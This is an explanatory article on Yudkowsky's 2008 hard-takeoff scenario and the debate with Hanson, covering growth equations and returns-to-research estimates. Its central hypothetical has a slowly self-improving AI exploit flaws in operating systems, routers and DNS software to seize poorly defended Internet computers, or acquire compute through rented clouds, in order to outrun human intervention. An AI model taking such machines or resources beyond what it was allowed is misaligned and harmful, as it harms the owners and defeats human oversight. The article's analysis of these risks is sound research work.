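# Yudkowsky's 2008 hard takeoff scenario: a slowly self-improving AI that seizes poorly defended computers

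## Hard takeoff and the debate of 2008

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level artificial intelligence (AI) to far superhuman AI within minutes to months, too fast for people to intervene. A soft takeoff is the same rise over years or decades, which gives people and institutions time to respond. The best-known advocate of the hard version is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, who published a blog post called "Hard Takeoff" on 2 December 2008. In one passage, he imagines an AI improving itself so slowly that it might as well have stopped. It breaks into the poorly defended computers on the Internet and uses their computing power to take off. The post was part of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

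Whether Yudkowsky's scenario could happen depends on four fairly separate questions: whether self-improvement tends to stall, whether more computing power would restart it, whether an AI could capture poorly defended computers, and whether those computers would be useful to it.

### From the intelligence explosion to recursive self-improvement

The argument goes back to the statistician Irving John Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagined a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile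 enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*). He also forecast that the machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better machine than people could. His definition doesn't specify how much better the new machine would be or how much work it would take to design, and an explosion requires the improvement to be large enough and the work small enough.

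In Yudkowsky's scenario, recursive self-improvement can begin once an AI is good enough at improving itself, even if it cannot yet beat people at everything. The AI improves the methods by which it makes improvements, so each gain can speed up the next. Yudkowsky's post of 1 December 2008 gives the example of an AI assigned to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming job, except that the AI uses the old algorithm for its own memories. Once it finds a better one, it can install it in itself and start the next job with a better memory.

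Yudkowsky disagreed with the many people who told him that humanity already improves itself in this way. He argued that writing, science and professional specialisation made later discoveries easier, but the brains making those discoveries have stayed roughly the same for the last ten thousand years. Natural selection produced those brains, and science has not yet redesigned them. In a self-improving AI, by contrast, the part that does the work is also the part that improves.

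Yudkowsky usually illustrated why that matters with compound interest. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), a follow-up post, a friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year and spends the $500 every year. His total receipts grow in a straight line, y = m·t, where t is time and m a constant. If he reinvests each payment, the growth rate depends on how much he has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, so the total grows exponentially, y = e^(m·t). After ten years at 5 per cent, the spender has received $5,000 in interest and the reinvestor about $6,300. After fifty years, the figures are $25,000 and about $105,000.

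Yudkowsky used these simple equations only to argue that a trend from before an AI starts improving itself is a poor guide to what comes after. He did not think they could describe a real AI. He expected a self-improving AI to either fizzle out or shoot upward, with growth at a pace people could follow being a narrow "keyhole" between the two.

### How fast is hard?

The slang word for a hard takeoff is "FOOM", which is a sound effect, not an acronym. Yudkowsky defined his terms the day before he published "Hard Takeoff". "Fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "FOOM" meant an AI far smarter than anything else around that could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

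Others draw the line between hard and soft takeoffs elsewhere. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts Yudkowsky's posts, defines a hard takeoff as one that takes minutes, days or months, and a soft one as taking years or decades. Sarma's *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) limits "hard" to minutes, hours or days, and counts a rise over many months as soft. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses three classes, which Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 6* (2014) gives as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A six-month rise would therefore be hard by LessWrong's definition, soft by Sarma's and moderate by Bostrom's. Under any of these definitions, speed matters for the reason Sarma gives, that a slower takeoff may leave people a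 chance to intervene if the first systems turn out to have design flaws.

Some authors measure the takeoff by its effects on the economy. The survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* includes a test by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. This is an unusual sense of "slow", since world output takes more than twenty years to double at recent growth rates. Ajeya Cotra uses the word in much the same way on the blog Planned Obsolescence. In the fast view she describes, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months of automating its own research, while in the slow view the world still becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated.

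The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the term "slow takeoff". Its author worries that policymakers will confuse how smooth a takeoff is with how soon it comes, and would be happy with "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard".

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias

Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University who had spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he had helped found in 2000. The two shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, and argued there through most of November and December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson began on 12 November by imagining a company whose tools improve one another until it can take over the world, and asked what would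 persuade an investor that there was even a tiny chance the company would succeed.

On 18 November Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should be working on how to make it friendly. Both thought that programmers might write a mind by hand or that engineers might copy a human brain into software, which Hanson expected to happen first. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent. Yudkowsky replied that he had not invented the idea and credited it to Good.

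Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a takeoff would be local, meaning that it would happen inside one AI or project and not across the whole economy. Yudkowsky wrote that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". Readers often remember the debate as a quarrel between a fast and a slow forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's position as gradual change, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries. This is a fair summary of how he thought improvements accumulate, but it is misleading about pace. As *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out, Hanson has also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months.

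Their disagreement stemmed from a dispute about method. Hanson trusted concepts that economists had tested on many cases of growth, and he compared the coming change to the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thought it was far too easy to invent new concepts for distant events, and wanted to see them work on familiar ones first. Yudkowsky answered that none of those earlier changes contained the self-improvement loop he was describing, so a trend drawn through them could not show what the loop would do. The argument probably went on for so long because neither of them had a self-improving AI to examine.

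"Hard Takeoff", published on 2 December, is the second of three posts on successive days. Yudkowsky gave the definitions on 1 December in "Recursive Self-Improvement". On 3 December, in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", he sketched the paths an AI might take and argued that the gains would stay inside one system. Before "Hard Takeoff", he had already mentioned, in a comment on Hanson's post of 16 November, an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computing power on the Internet and may then defend it against other AIs. In the 3 December post, he allowed that an AI could not take off just by adding a hundred times as much hardware if it already used huge amounts or made poor use of more. He thought this case less likely but could find nothing that ruled it out.

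Neither man persuaded the other, though they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in 2011 and Yudkowsky wrote a longer technical defence in 2013.

### The AI they had in mind

In 2008 nobody had a large language model. Many attempts at general intelligence were programs that people wrote by hand. The best-known was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer one statement at a time. Hanson praised it in a post titled "I Heart Cyc". Yudkowsky wrote scornfully that without the right algorithms underneath, such knowledge was only a tape recorder playing back human words. Machine learning existed too, but it did narrow jobs, and there was no practical way to transfer what one program had learned to a program of a different design.

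The posts reflect that background in describing the self-improving AI as a program that reads, understands and rewrites its own source code. A commenter on "Hard Takeoff" objected that a working AI would more likely have a small core program and a vast mass of learned coefficients, which the AI might find very hard to improve.

The leading systems of late 2026 look much more like the reader's guess, and like the "vast artificial neural circuitry" that Good expected in 1965. Their abilities are stored in weights, the enormous sets of numbers that training produces. Developers train and run these systems in large data centres. Many of them work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision, and they write code, including code for AI research. An agent that helps train its successor is closer to Good's machine designing a machine than to a program that edits itself while it runs.

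### What could make progress sudden

In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky described what could turn steady progress into a jump. He began with recursion, which he considered the most important factor and the hardest to analyse. He summed it up with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Growth was exponential when humans did the research, and he thought it would be odd if the curve kept the same shape once the improving computers did the research themselves.

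Yudkowsky then considered human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA and have similar gross brain anatomy, yet only humans build cities. This might mean that general intelligence has a critical threshold, where adding one last component makes a mind far more powerful. He put little weight on this argument, because the two lineages separated long enough ago for many small changes to add up, and an AI built by programmers need not follow the path of human evolution.

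Insight was another possible source of discontinuity. Evolution searches only near existing designs, whereas a designer who understands a problem can skip most of the search. Yudkowsky expected a break once an AI understood AI theory as human researchers do, for example well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. He placed the real FOOM there, though he thought a chain of improvements might begin earlier.

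A hardware overhang exists when there is far more computing power than current AI methods can use well. Yudkowsky compared processors running at 2 gigahertz with neurons that fire perhaps 100 times a second, a ratio of 20 million to one. The ratio alone proves little, since a processor cycle and a neuron firing are different amounts of work and the brain runs billions of neurons at once. He suspected, without offering evidence, that the brain needs so much parallel machinery mainly to make up for being slow. If so, the first good AI methods would already have fast hardware to run on. He added that people also make poor use of the experimental data they already have, which would be a similar overhang.

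The captured computers illustrate the remaining item, the resource bonanza, in which an AI suddenly gains a large amount of computing power while its methods stay the same. It could get this power by theft or by purchase, such as renting a bigger cloud. The bonanza overlaps with the overhang, which is the capacity available for an AI to acquire, and Yudkowsky had classed the poorly defended Internet as an overhang the day before. He stressed that the step takes little cleverness and is not itself recursive, because the AI gets more machines without getting better at using them. It matters because it might revive recursion that has almost stopped.

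## The scenario, step by step

In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky imagines a "semi-sophisticated" general AI, one that can do many kinds of task, running on a cluster of a thousand processors. The AI is improving itself, but it calculates that it will need another fifty years to make just the changes it has already planned. Yudkowsky writes that it might go FOOM eventually, but its progress is so slow that it has in effect "flatlined".

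The AI then examines "certain blobs of binary code", the form in which computers run software. The code comes from operating systems, routers and DNS services. Routers pass traffic between networks, and DNS (the Domain Name System) translates website names into numerical addresses. Millions of computers run the same few programs of this kind, so a flaw in one can give access to many machines. The AI uses what it finds to take over "all the poorly defended computers on the Internet".

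Yudkowsky skips most of the steps in between. The AI would have to recognise a flaw, write a program that exploits it, get that program onto the machines, make them do useful work and stop their owners from wiping them. He discusses only the reading of code, which he thinks may not take "what humans would regard as genius". Fairly low-grade reasoning might be enough if the AI could apply it to millions of bytes. He thinks people are badly equipped for this work, and compares a human programmer to someone with no visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight, who has to paint a picture pixel by pixel. One reader objected that acquired skill matters more than having the right sense, since painting with a brush doesn't come naturally to people either. The objection weakens the analogy, but an AI could still search code faster and more patiently than people without any special sense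 for it.

With the new machines, the AI goes back to improving itself. Yudkowsky does not estimate how many computers it captures. Later in the post he imagines a successful AI spreading onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, which for this cluster would mean five million processors.

The AI would have to work fifty times as fast to finish its fifty-year list in one year, and about 2,600 times as fast to finish it in a week. Yudkowsky guesses that a huge gain in hardware might make an AI of middling design only ten times as fast, which would still leave five years of work. At that rate, the captured computers alone would not produce a hard takeoff. The rest of the speed would have to come from the AI's improvements to itself, with each one making the next arrive sooner.

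### A slow AI, not a stuck or stupid one

Yudkowsky specifies that the flatlined AI "has not hit a wall". It still has fifty years of worthwhile changes to make and only lacks speed. An AI that had hit a wall could find no more improvements, so extra computers would only let it run its existing methods faster. His example of such a wall in *Sustained Strong Recursion* is a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into machine instructions. A good compiler also makes the resulting program run faster. Since the compiler is itself a program, it can process its own code and come out faster. A second pass achieves nothing, because the faster compiler applies the same tricks.

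He also excludes an AI that is "just stupid". He would not fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon, because there would be nothing worth speeding up.

This leaves a fairly narrow range of AIs that are good enough to plan real improvements and find security flaws, but not so good that they improve quickly on a thousand processors. Yudkowsky doesn't argue that the first self-improving AI would fall in this range.

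In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky estimated that an AI starting on 2-gigahertz processors, if it took off at all, would probably need either fewer than 10^15 sequential operations (less than a week) or more than 10^19 (more than a century). If the flatlined AI needs fifty years for its current list alone, its whole rise would presumably take more than a century. Yudkowsky added that a faster AI would overtake one that slow. The slow AI could speed up before that happens by capturing computers.

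### Stolen computers and rented ones

Yudkowsky says there may be "more legal ways" to get computing power quickly in the future. In his example, someone discovers an application with practically unlimited demand and rents huge amounts of computing power, "using only half of it to pay the bills". If an AI rented 10,000 processors on these terms, 5,000 would run the product and earn enough to rent all 10,000. The other 5,000 would be free for self-improvement. The AI could then rent more, as long as demand continued and suppliers had machines available.

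In another version from the same year, Yudkowsky imagined investors putting $100 million into a promising prototype, which would buy it a thousand times as much supercomputing power. The AI would only have to give a good demonstration to attract the money.

The argument requires a large gain in computing power to restart the AI's progress, but the AI doesn't have to steal that power. If the gain is also sudden, other people have little time to respond. Better computer security would make theft harder, but the AI could still rent computers.

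Rented processors sit together in data centres and suit heavy computation, whereas captured ones are scattered across homes and offices, where their owners may switch them off. But to rent processors, the AI needs customers of its own, a way to receive their money, and a supplier willing to deal with it or with somebody acting for it. Renting is probably slower than breaking in, though it would attract less suspicion.

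### The argument in seven premises

Yudkowsky never set the scenario out as a formal argument. Getting from the slow AI to a catastrophe takes roughly these seven premises:

1. An AI can improve itself slowly. Yudkowsky supposes this in the post and doesn't argue for it there.
2. It can capture many machines without first being superhuman. He states this, and his support for it is the point about low-grade reasoning over large amounts of code.
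3. The machines are usable for its kind of thinking. He assumes this. He writes only of what follows if the AI uses its new computing power "at all effectively".
4. More computing power speeds its progress enough. He states this and argues for it at length, mostly from the evolution of the human brain.
5. The speed-up compounds. He states this too, reasoning that each later improvement will run on far more hardware and so is likelier to lead to others.
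6. Nobody stops the AI or keeps pace with it. This is missing from the passage and comes from his other posts.
7. Its goals make the outcome harmful. This also comes from his other writing.

The first five premises would lead to a hard takeoff, and the last two would make it a disaster. In the legal variant, premise 2 becomes a claim about earning money. Yudkowsky also takes for granted that the AI is connected to the Internet and wants to improve faster.

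Yudkowsky defends premise 6 mainly in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality". He expects the gains to stay with one AI because AIs of different designs would find it hard to share their improvements. He also warns that people can't count on having time to react, because computers already run much faster than human thought.

Yudkowsky did not think his argument required extreme speed. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a list of his positions, he wrote that a FOOM lasting two years would still be enough for it. A commenter pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Another replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. That may be true of a project on its own premises, but an AI running on millions of other people's computers would be much harder to hide. The version in which the AI seizes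 computers therefore requires a faster takeoff than his general argument does.

For premise 7, the same list describes what he considered the default case. Researchers with shallow insight build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Some of the changes make it more capable but also shift its values. Eventually it can guarantee that further changes will preserve its values, which then stay fixed, whatever they have become.

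Yudkowsky does not explain in this passage why the AI would seize other people's computers. It could do so without malice, because computing power is useful for almost any goal. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) similarly argued that human survival takes scarce resources, such as energy, for which an AI may have other uses.

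The scenario requires all seven premises to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all seven being true would be about 21 per cent. Yudkowsky instead stressed that there were several routes to a hard takeoff. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he reduced his case to three slogans, about computers doing computer research, the steep rise from chimpanzee to human, and an AI suddenly acquiring a thousand times as much computing power. He thought a hard takeoff could happen even if only one of these held.

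This is a fair defence of hard takeoff in general, but it gives less support to the scenario in which the AI captures computers. If hardware were enough by itself, an AI could become superhuman just by spreading onto more machines. An AI whose self-improvement has flatlined also needs recursion, since it has to start improving itself quickly again. The scenario probably also depends on the steep rise, because that is Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting more computing power to help. His three routes are therefore less separate here than the slogans suggest.

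### What Yudkowsky claimed for it

Yudkowsky hedged the scenario. He wrote that the extra computing power "could potentially" restart the AI's progress and that the trajectory "can conceivably change". He gave no probability or date. He kept to the qualitative prediction "AI go FOOM" because he didn't believe any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff. He expected real progress to include jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and recursion to amplify even small irregularities.

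A commenter asked how, in that case, Yudkowsky could rule out a takeoff lasting six months. He replied that these were different problems. Predicting exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go is hard, but astronomers can estimate the size of the keyhole it must pass through to hit Earth. He thought a takeoff at a pace people could follow was a similarly small target. The commenter answered that an AI starts out tied to the human timescale, because people do the early work on it and it would rely on them for parts for a while. This is a good objection to treating human speeds as just another narrow range, at least for the early stages.

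Hanson (2008), in *Test Near, Apply Far*, had already asked for ideas that worked on familiar cases, and on 4 December he offered such a case, the start-up business plan. He imagined a firm that surveys many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all of them show either very slow or very fast growth. The firm concludes that a million-dollar investment is a bargain, since even a 0.1 per cent chance of the billions in profit from fast growth would justify the cost. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, however many of the models predict it.

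Yudkowsky agreed that the "vast majority" of AIs would not take off like this, but replied that some companies do create enormous demand, so no universal law prevents such growth. This rebuts the claim that such growth is impossible, but doesn't show how likely it is. Even if the human-speed range is narrow, an AI outside it could be on the slow side.

He was somewhat more definite about the main takeoff, which he expected once an AI could rewrite the standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An AI that can only edit its own code still depends on ideas that people worked out. To take over the whole process that produced it, the AI would have to come up with such ideas itself. Yudkowsky guessed that this ability would appear at around human level, but said his sense of this was untrustworthy.

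In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected sustained self-improvement to begin by the time the AI was writing such textbooks, and to carry it quickly to near the limits of its current hardware. The captured computers could therefore help a slow AI reach that threshold and later raise the limit on what it can become.

The commenter who had asked about six months thought the threshold could make the takeoff less sudden. If the FOOM requires an AI that can rewrite a textbook, people might have years or decades of warning while AIs approach that level. In the captured-computers scenario, the amount of warning depends on how far below the threshold the AI is when it flatlines, which Yudkowsky doesn't specify.

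### Other paths an AI might take

In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky listed three paths that his analysis allowed and three that it did not. The list does not mention captured computers, but they fit best with the first allowed path, in which programmers with little insight into intelligence build a mind that is dumber than they are but much faster. The mind reaches criticality, where each improvement leads on average to at least one more, perhaps through a sudden gain in computing power. It climbs to the level of a very smart human, comes to understand intelligence and then takes off. Yudkowsky called this the "major nightmare scenario" for the origin of an AI with harmful goals.

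Yudkowsky also allowed for an AI that performs many tasks well but cannot handle modifying itself. Its researchers improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps to average human ability. More hardware would do little for such an AI, so seizing poorly defended computers on the Internet would not make it take off. Yudkowsky accepted that this path would count somewhat against his view. Of the three paths, it is probably the closest to how developers built large language models, using larger training runs on more hardware, although those models now also write code for AI research.

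The remaining permitted path is for programmers who understand intelligence deeply to build an AI that can prove its self-modifications are safe, or at least not catastrophic. Having to prove this slows the AI's progress, though the programmers' insight speeds it up. Yudkowsky saw no other way to create what he called a Friendly AI, one that reliably has the goal of helping people.

Yudkowsky ruled out a self-modifying AI that starts out stupid, climbs to the level of a very smart human and then stops, because he thought progress around that level would be very steep. This suggests that the AI that flatlines in his scenario slows down well before reaching it. He also ruled out an AI that its programmers push past human ability and that keeps improving smoothly without ever understanding how it itself works.

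The last path Yudkowsky rejected was his reconstruction of Hanson's view, which he warned might misrepresent it. In it, many specialised AIs, none more competent overall than a person, trade knowledge and skills and improve together. The economy grows much as it does now but doubles faster, and the benefits spread among many owners. Yudkowsky objected that human-like skill in a field such as biology research needs a whole mind, and that such a mind could learn many other jobs too. He compared a system of narrow experts to a world economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. If Hanson's view were right, an AI that captured other people's computers might get ahead of the other AIs for a while, but it would still depend on them for most of its improvements.

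## Why self-improvement might stall or explode

Yudkowsky's slow AI can take off only if its improvements start to feed one another. That depends on how much each gain in ability helps with the next one, and on how much harder the next one is to find. His bond example covered two cases: y = m·t, where the owner spends the interest, and dy/dt = m·y, where the owner reinvests it. Both are special cases of a more general equation:

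dS/dt = g·S^b

Here S is the AI's ability as a multiple of its starting ability, t is time in years, and g is the growth rate at the start. The growth exponent, b, determines how strongly the AI's ability affects how fast it improves. When b is 0, the AI improves at a constant rate, however able it becomes. When b is 1, doubling its ability doubles the rate of improvement, so growth is exponential.

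### Three growth curves

Suppose that an AI starts at S = 1 and that g is 1/50 per year, so that it begins by improving at about 2 per cent a year. The solutions for three values of b are:

- b = 0.5: S = (1 + t/100)²
- b = 1: S = e^(t/50)
- b = 1.5: S = 1/(1 − t/100)²

| Years | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.44 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
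| 99 | 3.96 | 7.24 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

With b = 0.5, the AI never stops improving, but its first doubling takes 41 years, its second takes 59, and each later one takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. With b = 1, every doubling takes 35 years. With b = 1.5, the doublings take 29 years, then 21, then 15. They keep shrinking by the same proportion, so infinitely many fit into 100 years, and the curve reaches infinity at the end of that time.

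The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), doubts that anyone in the field believes in the infinity these equations predict. Those who use the equations expect some limit to take over before the critical date, and claim only that the curve fits well for a while. Yudkowsky also wrote in 2008 that he did not mean a literal infinity. He expected physics to set limits, though perhaps very high ones compared with the human brain.

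The curve for b = 1.5 matches the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario fairly well, since it looks flat for decades and still explodes. After 50 years the AI is only four times as able as at the start. Much later, it goes from 100 to 10,000 times its starting ability in nine years. The next hundredfold gain takes about eleven months, and the one after that 33 days. An observer could hardly tell the three curves apart during the first twenty years, because they differ by less than 10% over that period.

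### The keyhole

Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would either fizzle out or improve explosively ("FOOM") unless its returns diminished in exactly the right way, with irregularities in just the right places to smooth out everything else. He also asked why easy improvements should run out at or before the human level rather than far above it.

Ord notes that economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" solution because it requires the exponent b to be exactly 1. Any other value eventually gives a different kind of curve. If b could take any value, it would be surprising for it to be exactly 1.

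Another objection came from a reader of "Hard Takeoff", who argued correctly that m in dy/dt = m·y can take any value and that no value is special, so no line separates fast from slow. The AI doubles its ability about every 35 years if m is 0.02 per year, about once a year if m is 0.7, and about once a day if m is 250. All of these curves have the same shape, and the equation is useful for a forecast only if someone can estimate m.

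Even with b above 1, which Yudkowsky could say he expected, growth does not jump from slow to fast. With b = 1.5, an AI that starts slowly enough takes about 31 years to go from doubling every ten years to doubling every year, and about three more years to reach doubling every month. With b = 2, going from ten years to one still takes 18 years. An AI on such a curve would spend decades in the range that Yudkowsky thought it would miss. To get from "flatlined" to FOOM without that warning, it needs a break in the curve, such as a sudden insight or a large haul of computers. Yudkowsky did expect such breaks, so the keyhole argument depends on them more than on the mathematics of recursion.

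The commenter who asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff also thought that, without numerical predictions, he had no basis for calling the right law of diminishing returns unlikely. Another reader suggested that a lower bound on the growth curve might be enough to show that FOOM was inevitable, but did not offer one. Yudkowsky extended his comparison with the asteroid Apophis, adding that most of the universe is far hotter or far colder than people can stand. He argued that the human timescale, like Earth's temperature, is an anomaly that seems normal to those who live with it.

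The reply is logically sound, but the target is bigger than it implies. Yudkowsky's estimate of either less than a week or more than a century excluded everything in between, and a century is about 5,000 times as long as a week.

### The nuclear pile and the length of each round

By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the question as an open research problem. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) named the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more mental work an AI can do after putting its mental work into getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

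He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction in such a pile grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in small steps until k reached 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

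The reaction grew slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, when fission products break down. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky sketched three outcomes for AI on this model. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. He imagined returns that grow only with the logarithm of the work invested, so an AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back about 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the return to about 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AIs gradually speed up the growth of the whole economy, a view he attributed roughly to Hanson. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly without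 waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, for example by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing access to far more hardware.

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence for the explosive case. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not seem to become exponentially harder to achieve. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection also improved the brain without understanding how it works, so the difficulty may be different for an AI that redesigns itself by understanding itself.

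The number k is different from the exponent b. A pile with a constant k above 1 grows exponentially, so b is 1 for both a gentle reactor and a bomb, where k might be about 2.3. They differ in how much each round adds and how long each round takes. The comparison therefore weakens the knife-edge argument, because any chain reaction grows exponentially while k stays constant above 1. Fermi also hit the keyhole on purpose, because he understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance which layer of bricks would make the pile critical. Yudkowsky worried that nobody understands intelligence that well, and that an AI, unlike a uranium pile, may find ways around an obstacle.

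Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, for example the time one AI needs to build its successor. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes at least a month, growth can be enormous but cannot become infinite in finite time, however large the improvements are. Ord therefore expects any period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers, or the AIs themselves, can no longer shorten the generation time.

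This would not necessarily make the growth safe. Ord also describes curves that rise faster than an exponential but never become infinite, which the equation with S^b leaves out. In one of them, ability A grows at a rate of A·log(A). If A starts at 10, it reaches about 500 after one unit of time, about 25 million after two and about 10^20 after three. For people who had to keep up with such an AI, this would differ little from growth that does become infinite.

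### The case for diminishing returns

In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky ridiculed the idea of conveniently diminishing returns as a fairy tale, but several later authors have taken it seriously. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) starts from a formula in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which the rate of growth in intelligence equals "optimization power" (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (the system's resistance to improvement). If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI supplies effort in proportion to its own intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially.

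Benthall then lets recalcitrance rise in proportion to intelligence too. This could happen if the AI makes the easiest improvements first and has to search longer for each later one. The extra effort and the extra resistance cancel out, so intelligence grows at a constant rate.

In the general equation, b = 1 − p if recalcitrance rises as S^p. Benthall's case has p = 1, which makes b = 0. A milder rise with p = 0.5 gives b = 0.5, the slowest of the curves above. The result depends on how quickly improvements get harder, which Benthall doesn't measure. Benthall accepts that the model is not a decisive argument against an intelligence explosion, and rightly complains that Bostrom never gives intelligence a unit. Without one, even the shape of the curve is uncertain, because an AI whose test scores rise in a straight line might be doubling its working speed every year.

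Benthall's more specific argument is about prediction, which an AI needs for almost any task. An AI can predict better by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or collecting better data. Accuracy cannot go beyond perfect, and hardware limits speed. The AI has no intelligent way to choose its starting assumptions, because anything it learns counts as data. The data have to come from outside. Benthall concludes that software changes alone cannot produce an explosion and that the AI would first need faster hardware and better data.

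A limit on software improvement offers little comfort in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the AI takes more hardware. Benthall expects hardware and data to become harder to find as well, which might end the growth later. The argument about software is also weak because a limit at perfection restricts an AI only when it gets close, and Benthall doesn't estimate how far away present systems are.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find and that bottlenecks hold back growth. The history of computer hardware, agriculture and drug development supports the first point. All three have needed substantially more research labour just to keep progress steady, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

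The main reply is that the number of human researchers grows slowly. In the United States, it took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AIs did all the research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The workforce could therefore grow faster than ideas get harder to find.

### Estimating the returns to software research

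Most recent models of this race borrow an equation from the economist Charles Jones, which Ord sets out:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

In these models, A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above 0, software efficiency grows more slowly than exponentially.

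The result changes when AIs do the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so L grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the equation gives b = 1 + λ − β. Growth explodes if λ is greater than β, meaning the larger workforce more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the "returns to research". If the ratio is 1.25, doubling total research effort leads to 1.25 doublings in software efficiency. Whenever the ratio is above 1, b is also above 1, but the two numbers are not the same.

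*GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, uses a ratio of λ to β of about 1.25, taken from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues that covered fields such as computer vision and computer chess. With λ at 0.4, β is 0.32 and b is 1.08, just above the threshold of 1 for explosive growth. The model's uncertainty range for β spans roughly a factor of ten, so b could fall on either side of 1.

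Even a reliable ratio would not be enough to predict how soon an explosion would come. *GATE* starts software progress at 70 per cent a year. At that starting rate and with b = 1.08, the curve would take about 18 years to reach infinity. If λ were 1 and β were 0.8, the ratio would still be 1.25, but b would be 1.2 and the curve would take about seven years. Each curve would be a hard takeoff only in its final part.

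Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on AI progress and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for the ratio in three subfields of AI research. If the ratio stayed at these levels after AIs had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

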